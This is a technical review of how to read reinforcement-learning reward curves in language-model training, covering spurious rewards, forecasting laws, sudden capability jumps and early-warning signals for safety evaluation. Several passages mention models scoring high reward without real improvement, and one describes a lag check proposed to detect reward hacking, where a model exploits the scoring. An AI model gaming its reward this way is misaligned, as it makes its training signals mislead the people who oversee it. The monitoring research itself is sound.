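|---|---|---|
| 12.8, from the dataset | Yes | 74.8% |
| 12.7, more precise | Yes | 73.4% |
| 4, wrong, but the untrained model sometimes gives it | Yes | 57.0% |
| 929725, wrong and arbitrary | No | 64.4% |

The reward curves would rank the last two runs in the wrong order. The model that learned to answer "4" earned nearly full reward but ended up worse at mathematics than the model trained to give an arbitrary number. The second model probably improved because of the entropy term, since training with that term alone, without any reward, reached 63.4%.

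These gains overstate how much reasoning improved. Wang and colleagues attribute a large part of them, whether the model trained on one problem or 1,209, to the model learning to present its answers properly. In one example, the untrained model repeated a stray word and never gave an answer. Formatting probably explains less of the 9.9-point gain after step 500, since models tend to pick up the format early. MATH-500 is also contaminated for Qwen2.5 models. On Meta's Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, training on the single wind problem raised the six-benchmark average only from 17.5% to 19.0%, although training on the full set did little better, at 19.8%.

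When rewards are random, the training reward is unrelated to accuracy. Researchers call a reward spurious if it has no connection with correctness. In the version that Wu and colleagues replicated, the software gives each response 1 or 0 with equal probability. The expected reward is 0.5 whatever the model does, so with 1,024 rollouts per step the reward curve is flat, with a standard error of 1.6 points. Shao and colleagues had trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards in 2025. According to *Checking the Checkers*, its MATH-500 accuracy rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points with true rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse, and the gains mostly disappeared on the 2025 AIME.

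In theory, coin tosses shouldn't teach a model anything in particular. They push the probability of any kind of response up as often as down, and over many steps the pushes should cancel. *Checking the Checkers* lists three competing explanations for the gain, and considers the question open because the studies behind them used different models, prompts and clipping settings:

- The clipping rule in GRPO may break the symmetry and strengthen a habit the model already has, in this case reasoning in the style of computer code. Critics reply that the effect of clipping is too small for this.
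- The updates may make the model recall contaminated test problems more readily.
- The model may simply be strong enough to benefit from almost any further training. Supporters of this view report gains on models outside the Qwen family as well.

Wu and colleagues argue for contamination because only correct rewards gave a steady gain on their generated arithmetic problems. They also tried an inverted reward, given for wrong answers, which quickly destroyed the model's ability. The logged average reward then equals the error rate, so the curve climbs as the model gets worse. A sign error in the scoring code would produce the same curve.

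Other researchers think contamination is only part of the explanation. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) accepts that Qwen's technical report acknowledges possible contamination of MATH, but argues that random rewards with clipping mainly change the model's entropy. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) gave models prompts made of random tokens and rewarded the responses at random. The results differed sharply depending on whether the prompts also included an instruction to solve a mathematics problem. Its explanation is that a prompt can draw out useful behaviour that the model already has, and some of the random updates then reinforce it. Clean arithmetic may draw out less of that behaviour than competition problems do, so Wu and colleagues' result doesn't settle whether contamination is the full explanation.

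Random rewards produced about three quarters of the gain that true rewards did. So if the reward and the MATH-500 score of a Qwen2.5 model rise together in an ordinary run, much of the rise in the score might have happened without any information from the reward. The two curves would then be highly correlated, but this would be little evidence that the reward tracks learning. Training the same model with random rewards and evaluating it on the same test shows how much of the gain does not depend on information from the reward.

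### Whether the reward moves first

Verma believes that the training reward moves later than held-out accuracy, so it would not give early warning. He estimates that a real change in the model takes roughly 50 to 100 steps to show up in the training metrics in his runs, and he advises against stopping a run because of a flat stretch shorter than that.

His evidence is thin. His code for measuring the delay compares each reward reading only with test results from the same step or earlier, so it can detect the reward trailing the test results or keeping pace with them, but not leading them. It also leaves the overall trend in both curves, which can make them correlate at almost any offset. A fairer analysis would also compare each reading with later test results, use changes from step to step instead of levels, and cover several seeds.

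Training reward would be useful even if it moved at the same time as held-out accuracy rather than before it, because it is logged at every step, while the next evaluation may be 50 steps away. Single readings are noisy, though, so detecting a change of a few points requires averaging over several steps, which reduces this advantage.

### What a rise, a plateau and a fall justify

A rise in plain accuracy on a fixed mix of problems means that the model now gets those problems right more often. During the first pass through the data, it also means that the model does better on unseen problems of the same kind. After that, a rise is a reason to run an evaluation, which may well find no improvement. A developer can keep part of the first-pass advantage by holding some problems back and adding a few of them to each batch. With 16 new problems per step, any 50 steps include 800 problems that the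 model had not trained on before, and average accuracy on them has a standard error of at most 1.8 percentage points. This takes no extra compute because the run would sample rollouts anyway. The new problems must all come from the same source, or the mix will change.

A rise in training reward measures improvement only on problems like the training ones. In both the Skywork curriculum and the ARC runs, reward rose while scores elsewhere stayed flat or fell, so a rise does not support any claim about another domain. Nor does it support a claim about coverage, since pass@64 fell in Jin and colleagues' runs while the reward went up.

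A plateau in training reward supports few conclusions because it has several possible causes. The model may already be solving all the training problems, as in the single-problem runs. It may be stuck on problems it never solves, the filter may be hiding its progress, or it may have stopped learning. Verma suggests also checking the share of groups in which every rollout got the same score. If the share is low, most groups still provide a learning signal, and the plateau may be temporary. If it is high, most prompts provide no signal, but the model can still learn from the rest. In one of his mathematics runs, the loss was zero on 70% of the steps while the model improved steadily on the others. Only a held-out test can distinguish such a run from one that has stalled, so a flat reward is a bad reason to cancel a scheduled evaluation. A plateau also doesn't show that the curve has reached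 its limit, which has to be estimated by curve fitting.

A fall in training reward is rarer than a rise or a plateau, at least if most runs behave like those in *DAPO*, so it is worth investigating promptly. The first things to check are the mix of problems, the scoring rules and the sampling temperature, because a change in any of them can lower the average reward of an unchanged model. If none of them changed, something has probably gone wrong with the training. When Skywork AI froze the component that connects its image encoder to its language model, the reward dropped sharply and the responses became meaningless repetition. Skywork AI also found that a high learning rate speeds up early gains but can cause the reward to decline later.

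When training reward falls, an engineer can stop the run and go back to an earlier checkpoint without running an evaluation. The fall justifies less for safety purposes, because the earlier checkpoint still exists with whatever abilities it had, and a lower average on mathematics problems is no evidence that the model has become worse at anything the training problems leave out.

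## Projecting the reward curve forward

To recognise a capability jump, an analyst needs to know what the earlier trend predicts. Analysts usually fit a formula to the accuracy readings from early in the run and extrapolate it to later steps. A four-point rise between two evaluations when the formula predicted no rise may be more surprising than a ten-point rise that it predicted.

### The log-sigmoid and log-linear laws

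Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, describe an RLVR run with the log-sigmoid law:

$$R(C) = R_0 + (A - R_0)\cdot\frac{1}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

$R(C)$ is the accuracy after $C$ GPU-hours of training, where a GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for one hour. $R_0$ is the accuracy at the start of the curve, and $A$ is the accuracy that the run would approach if it continued indefinitely with the same method. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the run has made half of the gain from $R_0$ to $A$. $B$ sets the steepness of the curve. Reaching three quarters of the gain takes nine times as much compute as reaching one quarter when $B = 1$, and three times as much when $B = 2$. The curve is S-shaped when compute is plotted on a logarithmic axis.

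Suppose a run has $R_0 = 0.30$, $A = 0.70$, $C_{\text{mid}} = 10{,}000$ GPU-hours and $B = 1$. Its accuracy is 43% after 5,000 hours and 50% after 10,000. Around the middle of such a curve, each doubling of compute adds nearly the same number of points, which suggests a simpler log-linear law:

$$R(C) = R_{\text{ref}} + b\,\log_2(C/C_{\text{ref}})$$

$R_{\text{ref}}$ is the accuracy at a chosen amount of compute $C_{\text{ref}}$, and $b$ is the gain per doubling of compute. A line through the two readings in the example has $b = 6.7$ points.

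| GPU-hours | Log-sigmoid curve | Log-linear line | Error of the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 43.3% | 43.3% | 0 |
| 10,000 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 0 |
| 20,000 | 56.7% | 56.7% | 0 |
| 40,000 | 62.0% | 63.3% | 1.3 points |
| 80,000 | 65.6% | 70.0% | 4.4 points |
| 160,000 | 67.6% | 76.7% | 9.0 points |

The line is an excellent forecast for one doubling beyond the data and a tolerable one for two. It eventually fails because it has no ceiling, and it would reach 100% at about 1.8 million hours.

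People still use the line because the ceiling is very hard to estimate before the curve begins to flatten. Suppose the analyst knows $R_0$ and has readings at 5,000, 10,000 and 20,000 hours, and the last reading is by chance 58.0% instead of the true 56.7%. The log-sigmoid curve through all three readings then has a ceiling of 90% instead of 70%, and it predicts 74% at 80,000 hours instead of 66%. An error of 1.3 points, well within the sampling noise of a 500-problem test, moves the forecast by eight points. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) chose the log-linear law for this reason in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, since most of their runs stopped long before levelling off.

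### How well the forecasts have held

Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, mostly on an 8-billion-parameter model learning mathematics. They held back 1,000 problems from the training dataset, and every 100 steps the model made 16 attempts at each. They fitted the law to the average accuracy on those problems, so it forecasts held-out accuracy on problems from the same source as the training data, not the training reward in the log. Their training reward would have been a poor substitute because their final method permanently dropped any problem that the model solved at least 90% of the time, so the remaining problems got harder during the run.

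Each of these readings uses 16,000 responses, which keeps sampling noise to at most 0.4 points. In the runs with 768 rollouts per step, 100 steps generate 76,800 responses, so evaluating every 100 steps adds about a fifth to the number of responses generated. Accuracy on never-trained problems mixed into the training batches could be used in the same fit without generating extra responses, though it is noisier.

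Khatri and colleagues usually left the first 1,500 GPU-hours, roughly one pass through the training problems, out of their fits. Accuracy climbs quickly and almost in a straight line during that stretch, and settles onto the S-shaped curve only afterwards. With some of their less stable training methods, accuracy also levelled off early for a while, which would have distorted the fit. In their longest run, the fitted ceiling was 0.645 with or without the early readings.

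The choice of formula mattered more. A power law, the usual formula for pre-training, predicted a ceiling of 1.0 for that run when they fitted it to the readings from 1,500 to 50,000 hours, and 0.74 when they started at 5,000 hours. The log-sigmoid law predicted 0.645 for both ranges, close to where the run levelled off.

To test the forecasts, they fitted the curve to the first 50,000 hours of the longest run, then continued the run to 100,000. For a larger model, Llama-4 Scout, they fitted the first 16,000 hours and forecast to 45,000. They report that later readings closely followed the curve in both cases, but give no figure for the error. Over three repeats of the same run, the fitted ceiling varied by at most 1.5 points, and they adopted 2 points as a reasonable margin of error for it.

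These forecasts were easier than their distance suggests. With the values that Khatri and colleagues report for the longest run ($C_{\text{mid}} = 10{,}909$ and $B = 1.70$), the curve had made 93% of its gain by 50,000 hours and 98% by 100,000. Accuracy therefore had at most three points left to gain over the forecast period, so a guess of "no change" would have been off by no more than that. For the larger model, the corresponding figure is about six points. The tests show that the method can identify a ceiling when a run is near one, but they are weaker evidence that it can forecast the steep part of a curve, where a jump would be most likely to be mistaken for ordinary progress.

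A forecast also holds only for the training method that produced the data. In one comparison, calculating the model's final layer at higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Other methods broke down before reaching a ceiling. One recipe, modelled on DeepSeek's, became unstable after about 6,000 GPU-hours as more and more responses hit the length limit. If a developer changes the loss, precision or batch size during a run, the old curve no longer applies and the analyst has to start a new one.

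Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, ran a harder test by forecasting scores on benchmarks that did not come from the training data. They trained Qwen3-14B on mathematics in one run and on mathematics plus some programming in another. They fitted both laws to the first 200 steps, where the curves had an $R^2$ above 0.99 on average, then continued training to step 350, nearly twice the compute. Over the last 150 steps, the forecasts held up well for the mathematics benchmarks and for the average score, but much less well for coding and planning. Single benchmarks were also less stable than their average.

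The high $R^2$ did not show which forecasts would fail, because it measures only how closely a curve matches the data it was fitted to. It also did not distinguish the better law, since the two were nearly indistinguishable up to step 200. After that, the mathematics-only run stayed closer to the straight line, while the mixed run flattened and fell below it. An analyst at step 200 could not have known which would happen, so a sound forecast is the range between the two curves. That range is usually narrow at twice the compute and widens quickly beyond it.

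Cheng and colleagues also explain why such different formulas fit equally well. In their mathematical model, a language model first picks a strategy for a problem and then carries it out, and training mainly raises the probability of picking a strategy that works. When that probability changes only slightly over a stretch of training, both laws approximate the accuracy curve, with errors that shrink as the square of the change. The approximation gets worse over a wider stretch. In one example, where the probability rises from 65% to 95%, the error is guaranteed to be at most 4.9 points for the log-sigmoid law and 1.75 for the log-linear law. The proof is idealised, since it assumes a single training problem and a model that has stopped getting better at carrying out each strategy. In practice, a good fit over a short stretch should be expected whichever law is right, and the fitted $A$ need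 not be the accuracy at which the run will stop.

### Forecasting from pre-training loss

All of these forecasts need readings from the run, so they are weakest at the start. Shen and colleagues looked for information that exists before reinforcement learning begins. They trained small models on records of human chess games, then on written-out lines of play, and finally with GRPO on chess puzzles, where a model earned a reward only if it found every move of the solution. With chess, they could vary the amounts of pre-training and reinforcement learning separately, over 36 combinations, which would cost far too much with large language models.

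They fitted a log-linear line to each run and compared the lines with the model's pre-training loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token in text (here, chess moves) that it has not seen. Models with a lower loss nearly always scored higher after the same amount of reinforcement learning. The rank correlation, which is 1 in size when the two orderings match perfectly, was 0.93 at the smallest amount of reinforcement learning and 0.99 at the largest. The gain per tenfold increase in compute also grew with the number of pre-training tokens, with an ordinary correlation of 0.84. Put together, the expected accuracy is

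$$R = f(L) + g(N,T)\,\big(\log_{10} C - \log_{10} C_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

where $L$ is the pre-training loss, $N$ the number of parameters and $T$ the number of pre-training tokens. The function $f$ supplies the level and $g$ the slope.

A developer with a set of earlier runs could use a formula like this to draw a rough expected curve for a new model before training starts. A rank correlation of 0.99 means that the models come out in nearly the right order, but it doesn't measure how many points a forecast would miss by. For any run that stopped short of the reference compute, the accuracy at that point is itself an extrapolation. The formula also broke down on easy puzzles, where strong models were close to the maximum. Their curves flattened in a way that a straight line can't represent, so their slopes looked too small. The formula applies to success on a single attempt, whereas pass@16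 stayed nearly flat during reinforcement learning for all but the smallest model.

Shen and colleagues found the same pattern in a 1-billion-parameter language model that they trained on mathematical text, using 14 checkpoints pre-trained on between 10 billion and 200 billion tokens. The result is encouraging, but it covers only one model size and one subject. It is not known whether the relation holds for models hundreds of times larger.

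### The damped-oscillator model

The training reward costs nothing to record, so a formula for the reward itself would be convenient. Ghosh, Nimmaturi and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable GRPO*, derive one from the GRPO update. They treat the distance $e$ between the current reward and its eventual plateau like the position of a weight on a spring, moving through a thick liquid:

$$m\,\ddot e + d\,\dot e + k\,e = \text{noise}$$

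The spring constant $k$ represents the pull towards the plateau. The inertia $m$ comes from optimiser momentum, which carries part of each update into the next. The damping $d$ gets weaker when the rollouts come from an older copy of the model, because the updates respond to where the model was some steps earlier. A larger group of rollouts per prompt reduces the noise without changing the average path.

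The derivation depends on several simplifying assumptions. One number, the expected reward, has to summarise the whole model. The optimiser's steps and the delay in refreshing the sampling copy have to be small. The equation also describes only the approach to the plateau, because it replaces the true dynamics near that point with a straight-line approximation. With just enough damping to prevent any overshoot, and starting from rest, the reward follows

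$$R(t) = R_\infty - (R_\infty - R_0)(1+\omega t)e^{-\omega t}$$

where $t$ counts training steps, $R_\infty$ is the plateau and $\omega$ sets the speed. The reward starts slowly, rises fastest at step $1/\omega$, when it has covered 26% of the distance, and has covered 96% by step $5/\omega$.

Ghosh and colleagues fitted this curve to GRPO runs on GSM8K with three models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, two group sizes and two random seeds. For training reward, $R^2$ was at least 0.91 in every case. Because they fitted the curve to the whole of each run, $R^2$ does not measure how well the first half of a run would predict the second. Many other S-shaped curves with three adjustable parameters would probably fit as well.

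With 16 rollouts per prompt, the fit on held-out problems was good, with $R^2$ between 0.92 and 0.98 for reward and between 0.75 and 0.95 for accuracy. With four rollouts, $R^2$ mostly fell to between 0.55 and 0.69. Ghosh and colleagues attribute the drop to the small number of evaluations, one every 100 steps. But a three-parameter curve usually fits more closely when there are fewer points, so the likelier cause is noise in the measurements or a held-out curve with a different shape.

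They also propose a check for training reward that runs ahead of held-out reward. The analyst calculates what share of its total rise each curve has completed so far and compares the two shares. With four rollouts per prompt, held-out reward lagged in two of the three models. They call this a sign of reward hacking, meaning that the model exploits the scoring, but overfitting would produce the same lag. The check can also miss a large gap. If training reward rises from 20% to 90% while held-out reward rises from 20% to 40%, and both have always completed the same share of their rise, the check shows no lag.

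The most distinctive prediction is that reward can oscillate. If the sampling copy is $s$ steps old, the equation becomes unstable when $k\,\eta\,s > 1-\mu$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\mu$ the momentum. Ghosh and colleagues tested this on a toy problem with one prompt and eight possible answers, where the single-number assumption holds exactly. With $k = 0.12$, $\eta = 0.30$ and $\mu = 0.80$, the threshold is a delay of about 5.6 steps. As they lengthened the delay, the reward first overshot its plateau and then oscillated around it. The equation predicts that the reward will run away, but it didn't, because it can't leave the range of the scores. All their language-model runs had small learning rates and rose smoothly, so nobody knows yet whether large models show such swings. If they do, a reward that overshoots and falls back would be caused by the optimiser's settings, not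 by the model gaining and losing an ability.

For forecasting, the oscillator and the log-sigmoid law disagree about the end of a run. If every step costs the same compute, going from 90% to 99% of the total gain takes 1.7 times the compute on the oscillator's curve. On a log-sigmoid curve with $B = 1.70$, it takes 4.1 times. An analyst who used the oscillator would mistake the slow late gains of a log-sigmoid run for a surprise. Since the oscillator has no published forecasting test and the log-sigmoid law has several, the log-sigmoid law is the better default. (A separate line of work predicts accuracy from policy entropy instead of from compute.)

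### Readings outside the forecast band

A forecast needs an error band that covers both the noise in the new reading and the error in the curve. In the worked example, the forecast at 40,000 hours is 62%. If the test has 500 problems with one attempt each, the reading has a standard error of 2.2 points. If the forecast itself has a standard error of 2 points, the combined standard error is $\sqrt{2.2^2 + 2^2}$, or about 3 points, and the 95% band runs from 56% to 68%. A reading of 66% would then be consistent with the forecast, although it is 16 points higher than the accuracy at 10,000 hours, while a reading of 70% would need an explanation.

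The forecast's error is harder to estimate than the forecast itself, and the spread of the points around the fitted curve badly understates it. The best way to estimate it is to use earlier runs with the same method. The analyst fits a curve to the first half of each run, forecasts the second half, and records the errors. With only one run, the analyst can hold out the latest readings and check how well the earlier ones predict them. The error band should widen as the forecast extends further, and no published work supports a narrow band beyond about two or three times the compute covered by the fitted data.

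One reading outside a 95% band is weak evidence, because over 20 evaluations with independent errors, about two runs in three would produce at least one by chance. The easiest first check is to test the same checkpoint again with fresh attempts, in case the reading was bad luck in the sampling. If the reading holds up, the next step is to check whether the scoring, length limit, prompt format or training method has changed since the fit. A reading below the band often has an explanation of this sort. Khatri and colleagues found that in runs with 768 rollouts per step, once 10% to 15% of responses were hitting the length limit, performance usually got worse and did not recover without intervention.

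If none of that explains a reading above the band, either the model has jumped or the forecast was wrong, and the neighbouring checkpoints can usually show which. If the analyst underestimated the ceiling, the gap between readings and forecast opens gradually and keeps growing, whereas after a jump it appears within a short stretch and then persists. The forecast has to stay fixed during this comparison, because refitting the curve after every reading bends it towards the new data. In the three-reading example, a single high reading raised the ceiling by 20 points, after which the next high reading would look normal.

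A developer worried about dangerous capabilities can reasonably schedule broader tests as soon as a repeat measurement confirms a reading above the forecast band, without first determining whether it was a jump. Even if the forecast was merely too low, the model is now better than the developer assumed when planning its evaluation and security.

### Jumps that a smooth average hides

A run can stay inside its band while individual skills change abruptly. Suppose a benchmark covers many separate skills, and each switches suddenly from 30% to 70% at its own time. If a third have switched by 5,000 hours, half by 10,000 and two thirds by 20,000, and the rest follow the same pattern, the average follows the worked example's log-sigmoid curve exactly. A perfect fit is therefore compatible with either smooth improvement in every skill or only sudden jumps. Such jumps do occur. On DELTA, a programming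 benchmark, some kinds of problem stay unsolved for a long time and then become solvable quite quickly.

If one skill out of 40 jumps by 40 points, the average rises by only one point, which any realistic forecast band would include. In the mathematics-only run by Cheng and colleagues, the plain average over all 18 benchmarks rose from 36.1% to 41.4% in 200 steps. Meanwhile, the score on CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, rose from 11.8% to 53.6%, and the score on a tool-use benchmark fell from 30.9% to 22.7%. Nearly half of the rise in the average came from CoQA. The scores cover only the start and step 200, so it is unclear whether the CoQA rise was sudden, and part of it may have come from the model learning to give short answers in the expected form.

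The remedy is to fit a separate curve for each skill. Khatri and colleagues did this by subject in a run that trained on both mathematics and programming, and found $B = 2.05$ for mathematics and 1.09 for programming. Finer divisions increase the sampling error. If 1,000 problems cover 40 skills, each skill has 25 problems, and with 16 attempts per problem the sampling error for one skill is about 2.5 points. Forty curves with 20 readings each also give 800 chances for a false alarm, and a 95% band would produce about 40. A limit of four standard errors, or ten points, would cut that to about one false alarm in 20 runs if the forecasts were exact, and would still catch a 40-point jump. Real forecasts for single skills are less exact, so the limit has to be wider, and the analyst can set it only by measuring how far such forecasts have missed in earlier runs.

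## Recognising a jump after a long flat stretch

A forecast needs a curve that has started to rise. While a model fails every attempt at some kind of problem, its accuracy stays at zero and the log-sigmoid law can't be fitted. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) documented such a run in enough detail to work out what the log could have shown before the jump. They used DELTA, a benchmark they built from artificial programming problems, grouped into families with similar solutions.

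### From no successes to nearly all

Some DELTA families come from Manufactoria, a 2010 Flash game in which the player builds a factory that accepts or rejects robots according to the coloured tape they carry. Sun and colleagues replaced the game's drawn layouts with a new, small programming language, so no model could have seen solutions in that form during pre-training. In the HAS family, the model has to write a program that accepts a robot if its tape contains a given pattern, such as green, green, red, blue, blue. Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a 4-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, had a full-pass rate of zero, meaning that none of its programs handled every test case correctly, even with 128 attempts at each problem.

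Ordinary GRPO with a reward of 1 for passing every test and 0 otherwise made no progress, because every advantage is zero when all the rollouts in a group fail. Sun and colleagues then rewarded the share of test cases each program passed. That reward rose for about 100 steps and levelled off, with fewer than 0.01% of programs passing every test. When they switched back to the all-or-nothing reward from this checkpoint, the full-pass rate stayed below 1% for about 450 more steps and then jumped to nearly 100%. They report that the finished model solved the whole problem family. Since 1,000 steps took about three days on 16 GPUs, the flat stretch lasted roughly 32 hours.

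DELTA calls this pattern grokking, a word first used for something slightly different. In the original sense, which *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) describes, a network trained on a small dataset memorises the training examples and only much later, and suddenly, starts to do well on the test set. Its training accuracy is stuck at the ceiling before the jump, whereas in DELTA the training reward is stuck near zero. Neither curve shows that a jump is coming. In arithmetic experiments, the curvature of the loss began to rise 600 to 1,600 steps before the network generalised, but RLVR runs do not normally log curvature.

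### Repeats, failures and a collapse

Sun and colleagues saw the same shape in three more runs. They trained the 4-billion-parameter model on REGEX, a Manufactoria family with more complicated patterns, and on BouncingSim, where the model writes programs that simulate balls bouncing inside polygons. They also trained Nemotron-14B, a larger model from a different developer, on HAS. The curves cover only the training problems. The published settings list a single random seed, so the curves don't show how much the timing of a jump varies between repeats of the same run. On BouncingSim, the model could already solve some of the simplest problems, so it needed no warm-up, and its full-pass rate jumped to about 70% near step 200.

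In the REGEX run, performance collapsed when training continued after the jump. Sun and colleagues don't identify the cause, but Suk and Duan's analysis provides a possible one. They find that the largest safe update shrinks in proportion to $1-J$ as the success rate $J$ approaches 1, while GRPO's update shrinks only in proportion to $\sqrt{J(1-J)}$. Relative to the safe size, GRPO's update is therefore about ten times larger at 99% success than at 50%. Suk and Duan suggest that this explains why some runs stall below 100%, and prove that oversized updates can drive the success rate to zero. Nobody has tested whether oversized updates caused the collapse in the REGEX run.

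Some flat stretches never end in a jump. On PREPEND, a harder Manufactoria family, the partial-credit reward rose modestly and levelled off, while the full-pass rate stayed at zero. Sun and colleagues also tried training on easier families in place of the warm-up. Training on basic problems, then REGEX, then HAS led to near-complete mastery. When they replaced REGEX with COMPR, a family of similar difficulty in which the program reads the tape as a binary number, the pass rate on HAS stayed low.

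A flat reward can also come from a fault in the setup. In Verma's first run on Countdown, a number puzzle, every response hit the length limit and failed. The reward climbed once he allowed longer responses.

Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with GRPO to multiply numbers of a fixed length. With three or four digits, accuracy passed 90% within 100 steps, but with five digits it stayed at zero for all 1,000 steps. When they mixed lengths from three to nine digits, the model learned them in quick succession. When the mix contained only three, six and nine digits, accuracy on six digits took much longer to start improving, and accuracy on nine digits stayed at zero.

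This supports the idea that gaps in difficulty cause long flat stretches, but it doesn't replicate the HAS result, which no independent group seems to have repeated. Reports of such jumps also come from small models, the largest being Nemotron-14B. In large runs, published averages may hide them. Sun and colleagues recommend separately tracking the problems that a strong model never solves before training.

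### How far the new skill transferred

Sun and colleagues measured transfer mainly on BouncingSim, after training on the easiest level of six families:

| Test problems | Full-pass rate after training |
|---|---|
| New problems at the training level | 70–85% |
| One level harder | 50–75% |
| Two levels harder | 15–50% |
| Three levels harder | Below 10% |
| Some combinations of two trained skills | 60–70% |
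| Qualitatively new situations, such as perfectly periodic bouncing | Near zero |

Before training, the model had solved almost none of the harder or combined problems. A jump on the training problems was therefore a sign of new ability on closely related problems, including some that the model had never practised in combination, but not on problems that need a new idea.

### Why the average reward gives no notice

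A step in the HAS run had 48 prompts with 16 rollouts each, or 768 rollouts. At a success rate $J$, the expected number of full passes per step is $768J$, and the chance of none at all is $(1-J)^{768}$. The table also gives the share of groups with at least one full pass, assuming that every problem is equally hard:

| Success rate | Full passes per step | Steps with none | Full passes in 50 steps | Groups with at least one |
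|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 0.008 | 99% | 0.4 | 0.016% |
| 0.01% | 0.08 | 93% | 4 | 0.16% |
| 0.1% | 0.8 | 46% | 38 | 1.6% |
| 1% | 7.7 | 0.04% | 384 | 15% |

If the success rate rises a hundredfold from 0.001% to 0.1%, the average reward rises by 0.1 percentage points. On a chart ten centimetres tall with an axis from 0 to 100%, the curve rises by a tenth of a millimetre. Single-step readings don't help much either, because at a 0.1% success rate nearly half of the steps have a reward of exactly zero, and most of the others have one or two successes out of 768.

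A measured success rate of zero also does not rule out rare successes. If the untrained model was tested on all 100 held-out problems, it failed all 12,800 attempts. A model with an average success rate of 0.023% would have a one in twenty chance of the same result, and during training it would produce a full pass about every six steps. The true rate was probably much lower, since GRPO without the warm-up made no progress.

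### Why learning starts slowly and then speeds up

Suk and Duan show that GRPO's update on a prompt is proportional to $\sqrt{J(1-J)}$ times the difference between the average gradient of right responses and that of wrong ones. To a first approximation, each step then changes the log-odds of success by

$$\Delta \ln\frac{J}{1-J} \approx c\,\sqrt{J(1-J)}$$

where $c$ depends on the learning rate, the response length and how different the two gradients are. At a success rate of 50%, the square root is 0.5. At 0.001% it is 0.003, so each step achieves about 160 times less.

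Treating $c$ as constant, which is a simplification, gives the number of steps needed to get from a success rate $J$ to 50%:

$$t = \frac{2}{c}\left(\sqrt{\frac{1-J}{J}}-\sqrt{\frac{J}{1-J}}\right)$$

Suppose a run takes 450 steps to go from 0.001% to 1%. The formula divides up its progress like this:

| Success rate | Steps |
|---|---|
| 0.001% to 0.01% | 318 |
| 0.01% to 0.1% | 100 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 32 |
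| 1% to 10% | 11 |
| 10% to 90% | 8 |

The run spends 450 steps below 1% and then goes from 1% to 90% in 19 steps, with no change in the learning rule. If it had started at 0.01%, it would have reached 1% after 132 steps. This sensitivity to the starting point may explain why the warm-up helped, even though it left the full-pass rate below 0.01%.

With only 16 rollouts per group, the real dynamics should be more abrupt than this. The square root comes from dividing by the true standard deviation of the scores, but the software can only use the standard deviation within the group. A single success among 16 rollouts gets an advantage of +3.87 whether the true rate is 0.1% or 0.001%. When successes are this rare, the expected update is proportional to $J$ rather than its square root. Under that rule, the same 450 steps divide into about 405, 41 and 4. Neither timetable is a forecast for a real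 run, because $c$ changes during training and many optimisers rescale the gradient.

Luck also matters. *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026) points out that when a group contains only one success, the update is very noisy because it depends on that single response. The HAS run sampled 21,600 groups in 450 steps. At a constant success rate of 0.001%, three or four of those groups would contain a success, but at 0.0001%, about seven in ten such runs would have no successes.

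*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) reports a threshold of this kind for agents learning to change their approach after they fail. Whether they learned the new action depended on how many groups were expected to contain a success with it, and near the threshold the outcome was a matter of chance. A single run, whether or not it jumps, is therefore weak evidence about what the training method usually does.

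An experiment by Sun and colleagues supports the view that the delay occurs because successes are rare. They saved successful responses and, whenever the same problem came up again, added as many as three of them to its group of responses. The jump came earlier, but the model then took longer to reach full accuracy, probably because the saved responses came from older versions of the model.

### What could have shown the change earlier

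Sun and colleagues plot the full-pass rate and the partial-credit score. In the HAS run, only partial credit moved well before the jump, rising during the warm-up more than 400 steps earlier. It had levelled off by the end of the warm-up, so it couldn't show when the jump would come. Partial credit also rose on PREPEND, where no jump followed. A rise in partial credit is therefore a reason to watch a family of problems more closely, but only weak evidence that the model will master it.

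Partial credit can also rise for trivial reasons. If half of the test cases should end in rejection, a program that rejects every robot scores 50% without checking for the pattern. Counting only the programs that fail just one or two test cases would exclude most of these trivial programs, as long as the test cases are varied. Sun and colleagues don't report this count, so we don't know whether it rose before the HAS jump.

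Sun and colleagues don't plot other early signs either, so these can only be calculated. The simplest is the number of full passes over the last 50 steps. The expected count is 4 at a success rate of 0.01% and 38 at 0.1%, a difference far too large to be chance. The warning would be short, however, because by the two timetables above the run reaches 0.01% only 45 to 130 steps before it reaches 1%. That is about three to ten hours at this run's speed, and some of that time would pass before enough successes had accumulated to notice. In the experiments with saved responses, the software was already recording every success, so the count would have needed no extra work.

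The number of different problems solved shows whether the successes are spread out. Twelve successes on twelve problems suggest a method that works across the family, while twelve on one problem may only mean that the problem is easy. It is better to count the problems solved in each pass through the data than to keep a running total of problems ever solved, which grows even if the model doesn't improve. At a constant success rate of 0.01%, the HAS run would collect about 35 successes in 450 steps, most of them on different problems. With 742 problems and 16 attempts at each, the expected count per pass is about 12 at a success rate of 0.1% and about 110 at 1%.

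*Skill-R1* (2026), on agents that improve a set of skills over several generations, compares average reward with the share of tasks solved at least once. Between the first and fifth generations, average reward rose from 0.06 to 0.44, and the share solved at least once rose from 9.3% to 50.0%. That share was about one and a half times the average reward at the start but only slightly higher at the end, so it is most useful early on.

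The spread of rewards within groups gives much the same information on a more visible scale. *Goldilocks RL* (Mahrooghi, Lotfi and Abbe, 2026) gives the probability that a group of $G$ rollouts all get the same score as $J^G+(1-J)^G$, where $J$ is the success rate. With 16 rollouts, the share of groups with mixed scores is about 16 times the success rate when successes are rare and spread across many problems. A rise in the success rate from 0.1% to 1% adds only 0.9 percentage points to the average reward, but it raises the share of mixed groups from 1.6% to 15%. The share rises much less if the successes come from a few easy problems. For example, if the model solves one problem in 50 half of the time and never solves the others, the average reward is 1% but only 2% of the groups are mixed.

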